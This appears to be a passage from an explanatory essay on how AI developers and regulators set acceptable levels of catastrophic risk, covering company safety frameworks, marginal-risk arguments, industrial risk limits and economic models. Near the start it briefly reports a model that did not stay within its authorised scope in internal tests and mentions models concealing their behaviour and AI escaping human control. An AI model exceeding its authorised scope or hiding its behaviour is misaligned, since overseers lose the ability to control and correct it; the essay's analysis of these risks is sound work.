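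None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and they happened in tests that the developers had set up badly, so they cannot be used to estimate the rate of catastrophic failures. They are more like engine shutdowns in aviation, which are survivable and show how well the protections work. Anthropic used them this way when it raised its rating.

### Models that companies decided not to release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This refused step shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost because of a safety test. It does not show how often dangerous models get through, since a gate could stop this one and still have a high false acceptance rate for models that conceal their behaviour better.

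A refusal at this point also comes late, because the model already exists and could still be stolen or used internally by the developer. Anthropic, for example, uses its Model 2 internally but does not plan to release it, and Axios reports that the company is not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too dangerous to release, that it may be specialised for internal tasks, or that Anthropic may want to avoid speeding up its rivals. Anthropic's decision therefore can't be counted as a refusal on safety grounds.

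The size of a step is also hard to measure. Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general capability, a lead that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how far a model can replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

### Risk compared with what already exists

The ratings above are for absolute risk. Developers also use marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes this as generally sensible and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure. For example, researchers can give one group a model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a dangerous task. The baseline can also be the technology of an earlier year, the company's previous model or a competitor's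 model.

Comparison with competitors is the most controversial choice. GovAI describes provisions that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can already use the competitor's model.

Anthropic argues in its policy that total risk depends on every developer. It says that if one company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise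 to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

The baseline for measuring a new model's added risk can rise as other models are released. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. If the baseline includes existing models, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing.

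Suppose someone with 2023 technology has a 1% chance of carrying out a certain attack, and each of ten successive models raises that chance by 0.3 percentage points. The tenth model adds only 0.3 points compared with the ninth, but it brings the chance to 4%, three points higher than with 2023 technology. Bio-creep in medical software works the same way.

Marginal risk can be small because total risk is very high. The table assumes three developers, each with the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

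| Chance for each developer | Total risk | Total if one developer stops | Marginal risk of that developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 19.0% | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.9 points |

If three developers each have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, each one adds slightly less risk than it would if all three had a 1% chance, because the other two would probably cause one anyway. All three could use this argument to justify continuing, although stopping together would remove the whole risk. Anthropic's reasoning about pausing alone may be correct, but it supports an agreement among developers at least as much as it supports continuing without one.

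Anthropic places some limits on its use of the marginal-risk argument. It promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies partly on a marginal comparison, it must also describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Where the comparison plays a major role, the decision must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. These rules make a moving baseline easier to notice, but they do not set a level of risk at which the company must stop.

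### The rules for accepting a risk

In standard risk management, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable, estimates the risk, and then reduces it to that level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this sequence and warns that emerging practice in AI often departs from established methods or may undermine them. Under the main AI frameworks, developers are expected to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the frameworks don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

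| Rules | What the developer has to establish | Probability of catastrophe | Limit per model | Limit on the total over many models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Whether benefits justify the remaining risk | None | No numerical limit | None, though reports include an overall assessment |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | That safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | None | Depends on capability thresholds | None |
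| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | That there is an adequate safety case for each critical capability | None | Depends on capability thresholds | None |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | That the model's risks are acceptable by criteria the developer set in advance | Optional | The developer chooses | None |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say how unlikely such harm must be. A clause of the kind GovAI describes lets OpenAI relax its requirements after a competitor's release if it says so publicly, judges that overall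 risk does not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the competitor.

When a Google DeepMind model reaches a "critical capability level", a governance body within the company must find the safety case adequate before general release. The company kept this approach when it revised its framework in September 2025.

Thresholds like these determine when a developer needs stronger protection, but do not limit how many models it may release below them. Anthropic's rule for extra analysis between its regular reports is better at catching gradual improvement, because it applies when a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed. Five small improvements can therefore trigger an analysis together, even if none is significant on its own. After each analysis, however, the comparison starts again from the new model.

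The EU's code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and may include estimates of probability. They must then judge each risk and the model's overall risk, with a safety margin for errors in their tests and for changes after release. If the risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it or withhold the model. The code does not fix the size of the margin, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

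An earlier version of Anthropic's policy contained a numerical margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" (about 2.6 doublings). In a review of its first year under the policy, published on Anthropic's policy page (2026), the company said its techniques could not give confident predictions over such a buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. A regulator who wanted a margin before each compute step would have the same difficulty making predictions.

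Companies can also change their own rules partway through a series. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to be careful when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. That flexibility may improve decisions about single models, but a limit on total risk does little to constrain a developer that can revise it whenever a model would exceed it.

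### MIRI's criticism

Collman, Rogero and Brewer work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five company frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. None stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating that risk as a probability. The paper contrasts this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would stop.

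Collman and colleagues mainly object that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, without estimating the total risk. They compare this to crossing a minefield while avoiding only the mines one can detect. A developer would also have to allow for the chance that it failed to think of a dangerous ability, that its tests missed one, or that its safeguards did not work. Tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A defence that covers 99% of weak points may fail almost every time against an opponent that searches for the gaps.

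They accept that critics would dispute any number a company published, and think this would be useful because other people could identify errors in the guess and the company could revise it. They suspect that companies publish no numbers because of competitive pressure, since an honest estimate might persuade investors and politicians that development should stop. The lack of numbers doesn't establish this motive, because companies would also publish none if they did not know how to make a credible estimate.

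Anthropic has since changed its policy in ways that partly address this criticism. Its risk reports assess overall risk as well as separate threats, and must explain why the benefits justify that risk. In August the company also raised its risk rating to allow for possible mistakes. It still avoids fixed numerical tests, saying that AI is developing too quickly to specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

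This is a fair reason not to fix the tests in advance, but a company can publish a rough probability without fixing them. Even a wide range would help with a series of releases. Readers can't tell from the words "very low" alone whether eight releases would fit within a total risk of 1%. If Anthropic said the words meant 0.1% to 1%, readers could work out that the answer depends on narrowing the range.

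Outside review could address the suspicion about motives. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust may request a review at other times, but according to Mowshowitz it did not request one for the August report.

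## Attempts to set an acceptable total risk from AI

AI companies approve their models without saying how much total risk they would accept. According to a 1959 magazine article, the physicist Arthur Compton, who directed a major laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped the project if its chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Later authors have tried to derive a risk limit from the safety rules of other industries, the benefits of taking the risk, or public opinion.

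### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release enough heat to ignite the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the concern to Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski and others then studied it in more detail. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says the answer was absolutely clear before the first test in July 1945.

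The novelist Pearl Buck reported this limit after interviewing Compton for *The American Weekly*. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have proceeded if "the chances were more than approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

The source of the figure is unclear. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no estimate of the risk in Konopinski's report, and no result from which to derive one. Bethe wrote in 1976 that ignition was simply impossible, "not a matter of probabilities", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. When Kent asked him about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never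 corrected Buck's article in the three years he lived after it appeared.

Even if Buck's account is accurate, Compton was talking about one project during a world war, when he feared that Germany might build the bomb first, and was not proposing a limit for every dangerous experiment. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million corresponds to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

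The physicist Max Tegmark revived the story in 2025. He wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. The term comes from the study by Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues of AI models that supervise stronger ones. The constant is an estimate of the risk, whereas Compton's number was the most risk he would accept. The article, like Horgan, gives Compton's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's account.

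### What a risk threshold could be used for

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared the thresholds in industries such as aviation, shipping and nuclear power to see how AI companies and regulators could use them. They recommend using thresholds mainly to decide which AI abilities require stronger safeguards.

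Suppose a regulator decides that a model's release must not raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. Analysts would map the steps between the model and an attack. They might estimate that a model able to guide a beginner through one difficult step would raise the chance by 0.03 points. That ability would become the capability threshold, and a company whose model had it would need safeguards that cut the added risk by at least two thirds. At release, evaluators would only have to test for the ability, which is easier than estimating the risk from scratch.

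Koessler and colleagues would also let companies compare risk estimates with the threshold directly, but only as one consideration among several. A company that exceeded the threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. They are cautious mainly because the estimates are unreliable. A strict rule would also reward companies for producing low estimates. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, a company could ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack, so that none of them controls the final number.

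A company has to choose a threshold before seeing the results, so it can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose it, because most of the people who could be harmed have no say in a company's decisions.

The right level for a threshold depends on how many dangers and how long a period it covers. For rocket launches, American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 × 10^-6 from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 10^-4 for all three together, which is about the same total. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a period of 12 months might suit companies' planning, but a threshold that restarts every year has the same weakness as COSPAR's restarting window.

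Regulators choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying the level used in another industry, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied another industry.

### Stretching an industrial limit to cover extinction

Copying a limit for AI means extending it far beyond the accidents it was written for. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE said that an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site should have a chance of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing all 8 billion people is

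1/5,000 × 50 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.25 × 10^-12 per year

An AI developer who took one compute step a year could then accept a per-step risk of about one in a trillion. The 0.1% in the invented example at the start is 800 million times higher.

Other rules give very different limits. Kent started from a British limit for nuclear waste sites, which in effect allowed a 10^-6 chance per year of killing about five people. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows a chance of 10^-5/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people, so its limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that found British and Swiss limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths differed by a factor of 100,000.

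| Rule | Deaths | Highest yearly chance | Extended to 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 | 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-11 |
| British, one industrial site | 50 | 2 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-12 |
| British, nuclear waste site | about 5 | 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-16 |
| Swiss, fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 | 10^-9 | 1.3 × 10^-16 |
| Dutch, nuclear power (by its own formula) | 10 | 10^-5 | 1.6 × 10^-23 |

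The argument for extending a limit in proportion is that it keeps the expected number of deaths the same. HSE's rule allows 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year, and a yearly chance of 1.25 × 10^-12 of killing everyone gives the same number. Kent argues that the limit for extinction should be at least this strict, because a disaster that kills a million people is at least as bad as a million separate deaths. He would also count people not yet born. If Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for the next billion years, the number of lives lost to extinction would be about ten million times higher, and his limit would fall from 10^-15 to 10^-22 a year.

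Physicists have not always accepted this kind of calculation. Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York started a new particle collider in 2000, some people feared it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this happening over ten years was below 2 × 10^-8 and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called the multiplication "absurd". A second group of physicists had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. These figures were upper bounds, so the true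 risk could have been zero.

Two other objections to the extension are stronger. The first is that HSE's limit applies to one site, and a country has many. A country with 1,000 sites at the limit would accept ten expected deaths a year, and accepting the same total from AI would allow a yearly chance of extinction of about 10^-9. The second is that the limit reflects the benefits of an ordinary factory. If society accepts one expected death for every billion dollars of benefit, and AI is worth 10 trillion dollars a year, then AI could cause 10,000 expected deaths a year, which allows a yearly chance of extinction of about 10^-6.

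HSE also sets a limit of 10^-4 a year on each member of the public's risk of death from any one large plant. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 10^-4 yearly chance of extinction would put each person exactly at that limit. HSE's limit for individuals therefore allows a chance of extinction 80 million times higher than its limit for the population as a whole.

Industrial limits extended to AI can't give a precise figure for acceptable risk, but even the loosest of them, 10^-4 a year, would allow a total of only 0.2% over twenty years. Anyone who wants to accept several per cent has to argue that AI should be allowed much more risk than other industries, presumably because its benefits are much greater.

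### Weighing extinction against growth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones takes up that argument in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society runs AI for T years and then stops, which ends the risk and leaves everyone with the income they have reached. It chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

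- δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth rate.
- c is income compared with today's.
- u(c) is how good a year of life is at that income.

One more year of AI is worth having as long as its gain from growth exceeds its expected loss from extinction. The best moment to stop is when

u(c) / (c × u'(c)) = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Jones sets it at 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should stop when this value reaches 10.

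How soon that happens depends on a parameter γ, which describes how quickly extra income loses value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of income is worth the same. The left-hand side is then 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when income is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, and the total extinction risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If γ is 2, the left-hand side is 7c − 1, and society should stop after four and a half years, when income has risen by 57%. The middle column below gives Jones's results, and the other two columns come from the same formula.

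| How quickly extra income loses value | 0.5% risk a year | 1% risk a year | 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 5.3% | 4.4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 0 |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should never start running AI. A small error in estimating the yearly risk can therefore change the best total risk from 33% to zero. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% raises the accepted total risk, because society then finds it worthwhile to run AI for much longer.

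γ has such a large effect because any value above 1 limits how good life can become. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7, even with unlimited income, so no amount of money would justify a risk above 1/7, or about 14%. If γ is 1, there is no such limit, and a large enough income could justify any risk short of certainty.

Jones also considers an AI that helps people live longer. People would then be risking their lives to gain more years of life, so how they value money matters much less. If AI doubled life expectancy, someone who cared only about the expected length of their own life would accept a risk of up to 50%.

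Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how growth affects total risk when society can also pay for safety. With γ at 2, doubling income raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of income to 13, so richer people will give up a larger share of their income to reduce the danger. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. Faster growth can lower the total risk by making that fall come sooner. A risk of 0.5% a year adds up to about 14% over 30 years, but only about 7% if society makes the same progress in 15 years. This works only if society spends more on safety and faster progress doesn't make each year more dangerous. If doubling the speed also doubled the yearly risk, the total would be about 14% again.

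Nick Bostrom reached a far higher number in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence cured ageing, they might live for about 1,400 years. Building it would increase their life expectancy as long as

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

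where P is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any P below 97%.

That figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as the next one. If people discount future years by 3% a year, and their yearly chance of dying is 1/40 without superintelligence and 1/1,400 with it, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 44%.

The 97% figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom also considers when to build it, since safety research could reduce the risk in the meantime, but some people would die waiting. With the same death rates and no discounting, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.5% of the chance of success. If the risk is 20% today and research halves it every year, people should wait about two and a half years and accept a risk of 3.4%. If research cuts it by only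 5% a year, they should go ahead at once and accept the 20% risk.

Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. If future generations count equally, the case for waiting is much stronger. If humanity has another billion years, as Kent assumes, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of its future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion.

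The acceptable total in these models can be almost anything between zero and 97%. It depends mostly on whether AI makes people richer or keeps them alive, whether future generations count, and how much safer a delay would make the technology. Economists can show what follows from each assumption, but the first two are partly ethical questions, and nobody yet has good data on the third.

### Asking the public

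Since everyone would bear the risk, another approach is to ask people how much of it they would accept. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This suggests that most Americans want a strict limit, but respondents could have taken "proven safe" to mean anything from a 1% risk to a one-in-a-billion risk.

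To get a usable number, a question about acceptable risk would have to state the harm, the period, the benefits and what would happen if the risk were not taken. If the period is left out, someone who accepts a 0.1% risk might mean 0.1% in total or 0.1% a year, which is about 2% over twenty years.

The risk people will accept can depend even more on what happens if they refuse it than on the benefit. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge with a family on board. Almost anyone would refuse, because the jump would save only five minutes and have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. But many people would accept a 1% chance of dying in an operation that could cure a fatal disease, and Bostrom compares the choice about AI to such an operation. A survey that used the taxi example would probably find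 a much lower limit than one that used the operation. In both examples the people at risk can refuse, but most people have no such choice about AI.

Regulators would still have to turn thousands of answers into one limit. If, for example, 40% of people accepted no risk, 30% accepted up to 0.1%, 20% accepted up to 1% and 10% accepted up to 10%, the median answer would be 0.1% and the average would be about 1.2%, but the only limit everyone accepted would be zero.

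Regulators can also infer an acceptable level of risk from the risks people already take. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, used this approach to propose that nuclear power should expose each person to a risk of death of at most about 10^-4 a year, similar to the risks of routine living. But people choose many of those risks for their own benefit, and a driver who accepts the risk of a car journey has not agreed that everyone else on Earth should face the same risk.

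### Whether anyone could check the total

A limit is of little use if nobody can tell whether developers are meeting it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the expert's argument is correct. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

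Suppose an argument gives a 10^-12 risk of disaster. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 10^-6. That is a million times the calculated risk, and a more precise calculation would not change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 at a conference on global catastrophes. Under the same assumptions about flaws, even a calculated risk that low would leave the total at about 10^-6.

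Physicists have reduced this problem for the question of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere by checking the conclusion in several ways. When the Livermore weapons laboratory reviewed the question again, Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, noted that nobody has ever seen nitrogen burn unusually fast in stars, where it is extremely hot and has had billions of years to react. The laboratory also simulated a huge explosion in air, with reaction rates deliberately set far too high. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. One mistake would be unlikely to undermine both the simulation and the evidence from stars.

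Bomb designers were sometimes wrong, however. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, they assumed that one form of lithium would add almost nothing to the explosion. It reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed rules out the strictest limits on AI risk, but perhaps not the looser ones. A total of 1% over twenty steps allows about 0.05% per step. If a flawed safety argument led to catastrophe 5% of the time, evaluators would need to be 99% sure that the argument was sound, which is demanding but not obviously impossible. To meet a limit of 10^-12, they could accept only about one chance in 50 billion of a flaw, and no argument about a new technology warrants that much confidence.

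Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median among forecasters with a strong record was 0.38%. The two groups would reach opposite decisions under a 1% limit. Individual estimates vary even more. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, puts the probability of doom at 99% or higher, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, said the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Estimates differ partly because some people count only extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilisation or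 a loss of control.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers replace single guesses with explicit risk models. As in nuclear engineering, analysts would write down each step that could lead to a disaster, starting from a dangerous ability, and estimate the probability of each step. Independent experts would check the risk model, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance. Tests of what an AI model can do would be one input to the risk model. Where there is no data, analysts would have to ask experts for estimates, combine them and revise them as evidence came in.

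Breaking a risk into steps shows where people disagree but doesn't remove the uncertainty. The invented example at the start multiplied 10%, 5% and 20% to get 0.1%. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each of these figures is right to within a factor of about three. If their errors are independent, the 90% range for the product runs from 0.014% to 0.7%. If they are too optimistic about all three or too pessimistic about all three, it runs from 0.003% to 3%. The limit of 0.05% per step lies inside both ranges, so a regulator couldn't tell from this model whether the step was acceptable. Touzet and colleagues say that many existing attempts to quantify AI risk overlook such dependencies. They also warn that people tend to trust numbers too much, especially precise ones.

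### Who sets the limit, and whether it needs a number

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to how AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken charge of deciding what risk is acceptable. They work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and are mainly concerned with military uses. Engineers and regulators have set limits for dangerous systems since the early nuclear age. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers are discarding those limits, citing an arms race with China and speculative dangers such as extinction, while using terms like "safety case" in a much weaker sense than engineers do.

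They draw on Starr, who thought that in a democracy experts should only measure the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. Starr considered it a sign of an autocratic society when experts also make that decision.

The objection is strongest where AI becomes part of a system that already has a risk limit. If a language model helps to control a reactor or an aircraft, there is no obvious reason to let it fail more often than the equipment it replaces. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject comparisons with the average human operator, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. There is no established limit for extinction risk that could be weakened, but the numbers in the AI debate are much higher than those regulators use elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's worked example aims for a total risk of around 40%, whereas HSE's limit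 for individuals would allow 0.2% over twenty years.

If nobody can measure total risk or agree on a limit, governments could prohibit certain things outright. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed requirements. For example, the rule that no single failure may destroy an airliner applies however unlikely the failure is. A similar rule for AI might forbid any model that its developers cannot shut down. A company would find it harder to get around such a rule with an optimistic risk estimate, and legislators would not have to agree on what a life is worth.

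It is difficult to show that a model complies. Engineers can trace how a failed part affects an aircraft because people designed every part. Developers train an AI model rather than design its inner workings, and they cannot yet guarantee how it will behave. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, inspectors would have to enforce the prohibition with tests that sometimes give the wrong result.

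A government that avoids naming a number therefore still accepts some level of risk. Koessler and colleagues make this point about companies, which implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model. It also applies to prohibitions. With the probabilities from the invented example at the start, a law banning dangerous models would still allow a risk of about 0.1% for each model and 1% for ten, even if legislators never discussed either figure.
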